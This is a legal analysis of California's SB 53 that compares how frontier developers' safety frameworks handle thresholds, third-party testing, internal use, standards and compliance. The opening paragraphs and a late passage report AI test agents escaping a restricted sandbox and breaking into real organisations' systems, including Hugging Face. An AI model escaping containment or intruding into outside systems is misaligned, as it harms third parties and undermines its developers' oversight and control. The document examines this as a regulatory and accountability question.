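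After the intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases of its models entering real organisations' systems. Guru told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models, whatever the harm. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

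An incident that falls outside the reporting rule may still break other laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among others.

The reporting rule also does not settle whether SB 53's framework duties applied. A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. If the models in the test were above the computation threshold and a far more damaging escape was foreseeable, OpenAI's framework had to address that danger, whether or not this escape hurt anyone. Failing to follow the framework would also be a violation, even if it caused no injury or property damage. Lindsay told the August hearing that he could not yet legally classify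 the incident because OpenAI was still finishing its investigation.

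## What a framework must describe

In AGORA's copy of California's law, section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects and requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. One is the use of technical standards. The other nine cover how the developer handles dangerous models, from deciding what counts as dangerous to controlling how its own staff use them.

The list sets no threshold, test or safeguard. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous once it can give a novice real help with a known pathogen, while another does so only once a model can design a new pathogen by itself. Both satisfy the law because both have described a threshold, even though the second could release models that the first would hold back.

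However, the law sets a minimum by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A protocol is a procedure, so a page of principles would not be enough. Readers should be able to learn from the framework what the company's staff will do and when.

It is unclear how much detail the law requires above that floor. The removal of "in specific detail" from the bill suggests that short descriptions are enough. But the Legislature also found that reporting had to be standardized and objective, and readers cannot compare frameworks that consist of generalities. New York's parallel list, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), calls for a description "in detail". SB 53 gives no agency an express power to decide how much detail is required. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues included the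 level of detail among the choices California makes as it implements the law.

The table sets a short answer that would probably comply beside a fuller one.

| Subject | Minimal answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| (2) Capability thresholds | One level per danger, in words, and a statement that staff test models against it | Several levels per danger, the tests, the results that count as crossing, and a margin for error |
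| (3) Mitigations | Safeguards that staff judge adequate once a model crosses a threshold | Named safeguards for each level, evidence that they work, and what happens if none is enough |
| (4) Review before use | A manager reads the results before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, by what standard, and what counts as "extensive" |
| (5) Third parties | When the company brings in outsiders, or arguably that it never does | Who selects them, what access they get, and when their involvement is compulsory |
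| (6) Updating | A yearly review and a general test for a "substantially modified" model | Events that trigger an earlier review, and a measurable test for modification |
| (7) Unreleased weights | Encryption, restricted access and logging | Which attackers the company means to stop, controls on its own staff, and trial break-ins by outsiders |
| (8) Incidents | Staff alert a team that investigates and notifies the state | How the company would detect each of the four kinds of incident, who decides, and how quickly |
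| (9) Governance | One executive is responsible for applying the framework | Who can block a release, how auditors check compliance, and how concerns reach the board |
| (10) Internal use | Limits on what models can do on company systems, with monitoring | A list of risky uses, tests before each one, and checks for models that evade monitoring |

A framework can contain more than California requires, and an example published by METR (2025) shows how long one can become. The example draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. It includes separate parts on how the company decides which risks to accept, when it expects its models to reach higher tiers of danger, and how effective its mitigations are.

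### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision to release

Paragraph (2) presupposes that the developer uses thresholds, but they can be verbal rather than numerical, and having several tiers is optional. The developer must explain how it defines a threshold and how it assesses models against it. For example, it might define a threshold as "substantial help to a novice who is trying to make a known nerve agent", then test models on 200 laboratory questions and further review any that answer 140 correctly. The thresholds must also cover the dangers named in the statute. A framework that dealt with biological weapons but not with cyberattacks or evasion of control would be incomplete, unless the developer could show that its models posed no foreseeable and material risk of either.

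Under paragraph (3), safeguards have to depend on the results of these assessments. A company that gave every model the same filter, whatever the tests showed, would arguably have nothing to describe under this heading. But the law lets each company decide which safeguards are adequate, so quite different approaches can satisfy it, including the following two. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows staff to consider what other companies have already released, on the reasoning that Google's own release probably adds little risk if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards. This is sensible for a single release, but two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards to justify their own.

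Paragraph (4) concerns the review of test results and safeguards before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. "Extensively" is not defined. Ten researchers trying out a model for a week probably wouldn't count, and 5,000 engineers writing code with it every day probably would, but a company could draw the line almost anywhere in between.

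The published answers also differ in how clearly they identify who decides. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates receive a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh it. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Google may also skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if that body accepts the remaining risk. Some of those releases could count as deployment under California's definition, but the exception probably complies because it is part of Google's approach and Google has described it.

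### Whether "we do not use third parties" would comply

Paragraph (5) covers the use of third parties to assess how dangerous a model could be and how well the safeguards work. A developer might do all its testing itself and write under this heading only that it does not use third parties.

The wording offers some support for this answer. A developer has to describe its approach, and relying on its own staff is an approach. A large developer's transparency report must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the extent could be zero. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reads that provision as covering outside evaluators "(if any)". Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that developers who do not meet the listed criteria will have to report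 publicly how they fall short. On that view, a plain statement that a developer uses no outside evaluators is the kind of disclosure the law is meant to produce. Legislators also deleted the bill's compulsory audits, so they are unlikely to have kept a duty to hire outsiders in a list of topics.

On the other side, "using third parties" seems to assume that the developer uses some. The drafters made another item optional by writing "any criteria that trigger updates" in paragraph (6), which allows for there being none, but they did not use "any" in paragraph (5). If a developer could satisfy paragraph (5) by stating that it uses no third parties, it seems it could also state that it applies no mitigations and has no internal governance, and a document made up of such statements would count as a framework.

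This last objection fails because of how a framework is defined. A document without thresholds or mitigations contains no protocols to assess or mitigate risk, so it is not a framework. But a company can carry out such protocols entirely with its own staff, so "we do not use third parties" probably complies in California, though a developer would be safer if it also explained how it checks its own work. New York requires a detailed description, so a single sentence would be harder to defend there.

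SB 53 makes outside testing easier by not counting it as deployment when a developer gives a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. The developer can therefore bring in evaluators before it has to publish a transparency report.

### Updates, weights, incidents and governance

Paragraph (6) covers when the company revises its framework and how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". The law does not define that term, but a substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, so a company that sets a high threshold for modification will have to publish fewer reports.

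Under Google's test, the new version must have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A version that was much better at translation but no more dangerous would not qualify. Microsoft uses a numerical threshold for a related purpose. It screens a fine-tuned model for signs of dangerous capabilities if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists events that would lead it to update a model's report, such as further training that materially changes what the model can do. But that list applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and the framework gives no separate test for California's term.

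Paragraph (7) covers tampering and theft by insiders and outsiders, but only for unreleased weights, so a developer need not describe how it protects a model that anyone can download. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logging and staff screening. Google ties security to its thresholds, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. But Google can accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better.

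Subdivision (f) lets developers redact details that would help an attacker. They can also redact information to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

Under paragraph (8), OpenAI describes how it will detect, triage, investigate and externally report incidents, in that order. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The procedures are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The framework's only time limits are the "required deadlines" for reports to authorities, normally 15 days after discovery in California. The description doesn't show how well these steps work. About six weeks after OpenAI published the description, its test agents broke into Hugging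 Face, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it.

Paragraph (9) covers governance practices "to ensure implementation" of everything else. In one paragraph, Google states that it has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research group GovAI, criticizes Google for not identifying who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. These omissions make Google's framework much less useful, but paragraph (9) does not expressly require those details. Microsoft provides more detail, including on independent internal audit, board oversight and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. OpenAI names the legal entity responsible for complying with SB 53 and refers readers to an appendix of another document for more on how it governs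 deployment.

### How the published frameworks compare

That other document is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy. When OpenAI published the statutory framework on 28 May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Microsoft instead updated an existing framework in February 2026, and Google did the same in April. Meta also updated its existing framework in April, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

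The table compares three of these documents on the subjects where they differ most.

| Company | Thresholds | Third-party assessment | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | "May solicit" outside input | Covered "in some cases", for models that circumvent oversight |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical" levels for severe harm, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | "Where required or appropriate" | Review of "high-risk" uses once a model reaches certain thresholds |
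| Microsoft | Four levels each for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy; none yet for loss of control | Outside evaluators, depending on the model's risk | No separate passage |

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe their thresholds mostly in words, and none publishes the test score at which a model would cross one. A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but its final decision is a "holistic judgment". Google's weapons threshold depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". The GovAI staff member notes that Google does not explain how "severe" harm differs from "significant" harm, although that is the only difference between its tracked and critical levels for weapons. Microsoft's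 autonomy levels are easier to check because they refer to human working time. A low-risk model completes basic tasks that take a person less than an hour, while a high-risk one can complete work that takes a person several days.

A company's own definitions can also depart from the statute. OpenAI's description of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but not the serious injuries that California counts together with deaths. The difference may not matter, since OpenAI gives those figures as examples. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and omits the radiological and nuclear weapons in California's definition. OpenAI includes them but concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats. It reasons that a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material, specialised equipment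 and classified knowledge. A company could use such an argument to show that its model does not contribute materially to nuclear risk, and its framework would then not have to cover that risk.

Microsoft's entry on loss of control is the best test of the minimum that paragraph (2) requires. Microsoft lists loss of control among the dangers it tracks, but says it is still researching how to evaluate models for it and which risks to accept. This arguably violates paragraph (2), since evading control is part of the definition of catastrophic risk and Microsoft has no threshold for it. Microsoft could reply that research is its current approach and that it has described that approach honestly. The criticism seems stronger, because the paragraph refers to thresholds that the developer uses, not thresholds it hopes to have. But the criticism would matter legally only if Microsoft had trained a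 model above 10^26 operations and the risk was foreseeable and material.

No company in the table answers the question about third parties with a plain "no". OpenAI's "may" and Google's "where required or appropriate" are in one way less informative than a "no" would be, because a reader cannot tell from them whether any outsider will test the next model, and commitments worded this way are almost impossible to break. Microsoft gives more detail. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to involve outsiders, who sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes review Microsoft's own tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for external review, including how to choose reviewers and what access they get. That policy is voluntary, however, so the commitment may not be part of the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow.

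The differences are widest on internal use. Paragraph (10) covers catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, "including" the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Circumvention is therefore only one example, and an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would be another. OpenAI's statement of scope is narrower than the statute because it covers internal use only "in some cases" and only for circumvention. OpenAI could point to other parts of its framework that deal with insiders, such as staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, but those protect the weights more than they limit what staff do with a model.

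Google's answer is more complete. It identifies the internal uses that concern it, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, and requires a review before a model that has reached the relevant threshold is used for them. It also explains that it adds no further safeguards against misuse by staff because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. Readers can see that judgement even if they disagree with it. Microsoft does not address what happens once its staff start using a model, though it could argue that it screens models from the training stage onwards, and so before anyone uses them.

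### Attempts to score the frameworks

No published study appears to have scored frameworks against California's ten subjects. The closest, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions. It appeared before SB 53 took effect and before the current OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta documents existed. It suggests that regulators could use such assessments to check whether frameworks meet legal requirements.

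A weighted score would be a poor guide to compliance, though. SB 53 requires a framework to describe "all" the subjects, so a strong description of one cannot make up for omitting another. If the ten subjects carried equal weight, a framework that describes nine perfectly and omits one would score 90% but break the law, while one that describes all ten thinly might score 20% and comply.

The same caution applies to the letter grades in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI was one of three companies with failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades cover each company overall, not just its framework.

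The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". In its view, they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. SB 53 does not expressly require any of the three. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. SB 53 does not require that commitment either, so a framework could fall short on every point the reviewers raised and still comply.

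### Disclosure or fixed safety rules

Critics see this as the law's basic weakness. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 itself, rather than any company's framework, against ten principles on a four-level scale. It finds partial alignment on three, vague alignment on five and none on two. It argues that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It points out that the law does not prohibit any deployment, require independent audits or require developers to be able to shut a model down.

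Some of the low marks reflect the choice of principles. One of the two zeros is for data stewardship, which includes intellectual property in training data and has little to do with mass casualties. "Intentions" is too weak a word for a document that the law requires the company to follow. But the central point is correct, because a developer that wrote down a reckless threshold and kept to it would not violate the framework duty.

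Defenders reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency as a first step, arguing that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in flexible rules, warns against locking in technical approaches that may not make sense later.

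The frameworks contain some evidence for this. Microsoft screens its models only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes can no longer distinguish between them. A benchmark named in a statute could become useless within a few years, and the Legislature would have to keep replacing it. Google added its tracked levels, reorganised its treatment of misalignment and raised its recommended security in a single update seven months after the previous version. SB 53's fixed technical number, the 10^26 threshold, already has the problem defenders describe.

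This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring safety at all. A law could forbid the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done, without specifying how to measure it. It could also require an independent assessment and let the assessor choose the methods. Neither rule would become outdated when a benchmark did. They would have other drawbacks, since it is hard to predict what would count as "unreasonable" and the auditing industry is young.

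In finding (p), the Legislature said it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would also depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. SB 53 contains no general duty to take that care. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which makes the quality of the descriptions especially important, because lawmakers can learn little from frameworks full of "may" and "as appropriate". There was also a political reason to require less. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

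## How standards enter a framework

The first item on SB 53's list of framework contents, section 22757.12(a)(1) in AGORA's copy, requires a developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The item was a late addition, absent from the required contents in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis. But the official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, gives it as the only example of what a framework must describe. Someone who reads only the digest could easily mistake this for a requirement to adopt outside standards.

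### What the words require

The wording allows three readings:

- a duty to adopt, under which the developer must build recognised standards into its framework
- a duty to explain, under which it must identify the standards it uses, if any, and show how they affect its procedures
- a duty to state an attitude, under which "we support international standards and follow their development" would be enough

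Some summaries make the item sound more like a requirement to adopt standards because they leave out the word "approaches". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the item as covering how a company "incorporates" standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum refers to documenting "alignment" with them. Tran (2025) goes further in *Governing Frontier AI*, describing developers as incorporating standards "into their systems", whereas the statute refers only to incorporating them into the framework, which is a document.

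The law probably does not require developers to adopt any standards. The best argument that it does is that a company cannot describe how it incorporates standards unless it incorporates some. But the law's operative verb is "describes", and the committee's September analysis explains that developers need only disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Paragraph (c)(4) of the same section encourages developers to match industry best practice in their transparency reports but expressly does not require it. The Legislature is unlikely to have made best practice optional there and compulsory here without saying so. A duty to adopt would also be unworkable, since the law does not identify which standards a developer would have to adopt or provide a rule for when two of them conflict.

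The wording best fits a duty to explain how the developer incorporates standards into its framework. Requiring only a statement of the developer's attitude toward standards would ask too little, because a company could support standards, use none of them, and tell readers nothing about how standards enter its framework. A developer that uses no outside standards could probably comply by saying so and explaining how it reached that decision, for the same reasons that a developer can probably disclose that it uses no outside evaluators. The New York State Senate's text requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" incorporating standards, so merely listing their names would be riskier there.

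Neither law names a standard or a body that decides what counts as one. It is unclear, for instance, whether a "national standard" has to be American, or how many companies make an industry consensus. In finding (l), the Legislature called creating, using and publishing frameworks an "industry best practice", the only practice it described that way. These gaps would matter more if developers had to adopt standards. A developer that lists a document under the wrong category has still told readers that it uses the document. A framework that discussed international standards but ignored the other two categories would be easier to fault.

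### American guidance

The obvious candidate for a national standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong.

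The document's one strong recommendation on catastrophic risk is that, where such risks are present, an organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them sufficiently. But it gives no test for deciding when a model presents such risks. The Generative AI Profile, a supplement from July 2024, lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It suggests actions for each but also sets no capability thresholds.

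NIST's guidance on the misuse of foundation models is closer to SB 53's subject because it covers biological, chemical and cyber threats. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, issued a second draft in January 2025. A developer can use the draft, but calling it a national standard would be hard to justify.

That institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and despite its name, its most visible work in 2026 has been testing. According to CSIS, it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it had earlier with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House briefly considered making review compulsory after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, but the order it released in June created only a voluntary scheme. A framework could cite the agreements as best practice because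 they are evidence of what five leading developers do, but they are not a published text that another company could follow.

### International standards

ISO/IEC 42001, issued in 2023 by two international standards bodies, is the leading candidate for an international standard. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs* describes it as a standard for establishing, implementing, maintaining and improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits through which an organisation controls its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard.

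The standard governs process and lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers with very different danger thresholds could both hold certificates. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a system for making decisions about risk, but it is very little evidence of whether those decisions are safe.

Other ISO/IEC standards cover narrower subjects. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, is directly relevant to protecting unreleased model weights. Many of the others address harms that SB 53 does not cover. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) scored the August 2025 version of the bill and recommended additions on fairness and privacy. It matched each addition to several ISO/IEC standards, all of which a developer could adopt without addressing mass casualties.

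The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards and identifies where they agree, where they differ and how each could strengthen the other. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, includes routine audits, which many frameworks lack, but does not include the frameworks' thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

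### Industry consensus and the EU code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 it published technical reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds and mitigations, which are almost exactly the subjects of paragraphs (2) and (3). Its members are the companies the law regulates, which weakens it as a source of standards.

Another way to find a consensus is to compare what companies have written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does this for twelve developers, including smaller ones such as Cohere and Magic, using policies from before SB 53 took effect. Agreement among twelve developers is better evidence of consensus than a report from a trade body. It is weaker evidence of what is best, though. If all twelve left out numerical thresholds, that would be the industry consensus but still a poor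 practice.

The EU's code of practice addresses catastrophic risk most fully. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares the code with five companies' frameworks, quotes its main requirements. Developers that sign the code commit to applying safety measures throughout a model's life, so that systemic risks stay acceptable, and to giving their models and physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. SB 53 requires a company only to describe and follow its own approach to both. The code also covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, including large-scale manipulation of the public.

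It is doubtful that the code is a "standard". The EU's AI Act distinguishes the two, letting developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. The code is also hard to call an "international standard" because it belongs to one regional legal system. It is better described as industry-consensus best practice, since independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others, and most leading American developers signed it, though Meta refused in 2025. The classification has little practical effect on a California framework, because a developer that uses the code can name it and explain how it is used.

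### How developers cite them

OpenAI's statutory framework of May 2026 refers to outside standards in several ways, and the differences in wording matter because the law requires OpenAI to comply with what it wrote.

| OpenAI's wording | What it refers to | Probable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "Informed by" | ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and frontier safety laws | To have taken them into account |
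| "Draws on" | METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and industry best practices | The same |
| "Aligned with" | ISO 27001 and three related security and privacy standards | To keep its security programme broadly consistent with them |
| "Validated through" | ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, which check over a period whether security controls work | To keep the certification and continue the audits |

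The commitments are firmest on information security, which has mature standards and an established auditing industry. For the dangers particular to frontier models, OpenAI says only that standards informed its approach. It does not explain which of its procedures come from ISO 42001 or from NIST, so a reader cannot tell what difference either made. It does commit to assessing the framework every year, taking account of "new industry best practices and standards". Naming the standards and describing this yearly assessment is probably enough for California, but seems sparse given New York's requirement of detail.

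OpenAI makes a stronger promise about the EU code. If its yearly assessment finds that it has not adhered to the code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. This promise appears in the document OpenAI designates as its California framework, so the Attorney General could argue that breaking the promise also violates SB 53. OpenAI would answer that the sentence's opening words limit the promise to the EU code, and that seems the better view.

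Anthropic has gone further than being "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001. In an August 2025 summary of its voluntary commitments, written before SB 53 passed, Anthropic (2025) reported that it had obtained certification for its AI management system, helped NIST with the companion playbook to the Risk Management Framework, and co-founded the Frontier Model Forum. The company published its statutory framework in December 2025, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. A certificate mentioned only on a page of voluntary commitments does not bind the company under SB 53, even if there is good evidence that the management system exists.

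Google's use of the RAND security scale falls between these approaches, because the scale is specific but Google treats its levels only as recommendations.

### "We follow" and "we are informed by"

Suppose a developer writes in its framework, "We follow ISO/IEC 42001 in developing all our frontier models." The standard requires internal audits at planned intervals. The developer plans a yearly audit, then skips it two years in a row to save time. SB 53 does not itself require audits, but it does require the developer to comply with its framework, which commits the developer to following the standard. The Attorney General would therefore have a good case that the developer violated SB 53 by skipping the audits.

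If the facts were the same but the sentence read "Our approach is informed by ISO/IEC 42001," skipping the audits would be consistent with the framework, because a company can consider a standard and reject parts of it. The sentence would be false only if the developer had never consulted the standard.

A promise to follow an outside document has less force when the document is advisory. If a developer writes that it follows NIST's framework but keeps training a model that plainly poses a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could point to the framework's recommendation to stop. The developer could reply that NIST wrote "should" and called the document voluntary, so following it only means giving its advice serious weight. Neither argument is clearly right, and a developer that wants to be bound would do better to copy the recommendation into its own framework as a rule.

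References of this kind raise two drafting problems. First, standards change. "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" identifies a fixed text, but "ISO/IEC 42001" might mean whichever edition is current, in which case a revision to the standard would change the developer's obligations. Second, ISO sells its standards, so members of the public may have to pay to find out what a developer has promised in its published framework. A developer can solve both problems by stating in its own words the requirements it has adopted.

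The duty to comply gives a developer a reason to say it is informed by a standard rather than that it follows one. Either wording satisfies paragraph (1), but a developer that says it follows a standard takes on a legal risk. Anthropic has argued for flexible requirements that can adapt "as consensus best practices emerge". SB 53 allows for that, but its standards paragraph doesn't require a developer that is only informed by a standard to commit to following it once a consensus exists.

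### What a federal rule can replace

Both laws let developers satisfy one state duty, reporting critical safety incidents, by complying with a federal rule. Under California's section 22757.13(h), Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer must declare to Cal OES that it intends to use the designated document. From then on, meeting the federal requirements counts as complying with "this section", and failing to meet them violates state law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this option.

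The words "this section" refer to section 22757.13, so a federal designation cannot replace the duties in section 22757.12. Those include the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, and to send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments for internal model use.

The New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment has the same effect because it allows substitution only for the subdivision on reporting incidents. It also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal incident reports at the same time they file them. The two states could also disagree about the same federal rule. A ten-day reporting deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours, so Cal OES might be able to designate the rule when New York could not.

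This mechanism covers only incident reports, though commentators sometimes describe it more broadly. Tran, for example, presents it as a bridge that lets California recognise federal measures "as satisfying state requirements", without mentioning that limit. OpenAI (2025) had hoped for something wider. Its August 2025 letter argued that a state could not match the capacity for safety testing offered by the EU code and bodies such as CAISI, and that states should encourage developers to work with them. The Legislature did not make such work a substitute for the framework, so a developer must still publish one even if CAISI tests its models before every release or it has signed the EU code. The developer can use the same document for California and the EU code, as OpenAI does, if it covers all ten of California's subjects.

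## The duty to comply with one's own framework

In AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it can lead to a civil penalty. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists this failure separately from failing to publish a required document and from making false statements about risk. A developer that publishes a complete framework and says nothing false about it can therefore still break the law by not following it.

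Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety policy mostly risked its reputation. Consumer-protection law could treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a state would normally have to show that the promise was likely to mislead people. Under the adherence duty, the state only has to show what the framework required and that the company did something else. This can still be difficult because the company chose the framework's wording.

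### What each verb adds

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every frontier model before release. If the developer publishes the framework but never appoints the committee, it has not implemented the framework. If the committee reviews five models but the developer releases a sixth without review, the developer has implemented the framework but not complied with it.

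A developer can also fail to implement a procedure before it breaks any specific promise. For example, a framework might require extra security within a week of a model reaching a certain danger level. If no model has reached that level, the week has not started. But a developer with no plan, staff or equipment for the change has hardly implemented that part of its framework. The penalty section refers to failing to comply but not to failing to implement, so the Attorney General would have to argue that a company cannot comply with procedures it never set up. In this example, that argument would be weak until a model reached the danger level.

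The subdivision requires a developer to comply with its framework, but it also requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, and it is not obvious how a developer complies with a description. A present-tense statement about a procedure, such as "Our security team reviews access to model weights every month," is better read as a commitment to continue the procedure, though a company might later argue that it only reported its practice on the day of publication. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols, and protocols are meant for staff to follow.

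Much of OpenAI's statutory framework takes this form. For example, OpenAI writes that models covered by the framework "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment, so releasing one without them would be a breach. OpenAI also says it is in the early stages of developing an approach to harmful manipulation, but this describes no procedure for it to comply with.

### What a state would have to prove

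The Attorney General would have to prove that the company was a large frontier developer, that a particular document was its framework at the time, that the document required something, and that the company did not do it. The usual civil standard is that each of these is more likely true than not. The adherence duty does not mention intent or harm, so the state would not have to prove that the company meant to break its framework or that doing so harmed anyone.

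A violation is easiest to prove when the commitment in the company's framework is specific. If the company commits to a cybersecurity test before every release, and its test logs begin six days after a release, the logs nearly prove the violation. It is harder to prove that a company broke a commitment to "sufficient" safeguards, because both sides will need expert witnesses on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

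Some promises also require a developer to create records that could serve as evidence. OpenAI's statutory framework commits it to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An investigator could ask for the document, and if OpenAI had never written it, that failure would itself be a breach.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that because SB 53 does not require audits, the state may enforce it only in "fairly egregious cases". Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic and say SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The group's warning is persuasive for internal procedures, which outsiders seldom see, but less so for model releases. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model,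 and the report can contain the main evidence against the developer.

A safeguard can also fail without any breach of the framework. OpenAI's framework states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited ability to send data out. The test agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from such an environment. The escape alone does not prove a breach, because OpenAI did not promise that the sandbox would hold. The Attorney General would need further evidence, such as proof that staff had left the restrictions off without a reason that "by default" would cover. If OpenAI had written that no model under test would reach the internet, the escape would have been enough to prove a breach.

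### How single words change a promise

If a developer releases a frontier model that no outside laboratory has tested, its framework's wording on outside testing determines whether it has broken the framework.

| Wording in the framework | Did the release break the promise? |
|---|---|
| "An outside laboratory will test every frontier model before release." | Yes |
| "We may ask an outside laboratory to test a frontier model before release." | No, because the sentence only permits testing |
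| "We aim to have an outside laboratory test every frontier model before release." | Only if the company made no real attempt |
| "An outside laboratory will test frontier models before release where appropriate." | Only if the company never considered the question or had no reasonable basis for its answer |
| "An outside laboratory will test every frontier model before release unless leadership decides otherwise." | Only if leadership made no such decision before the release |

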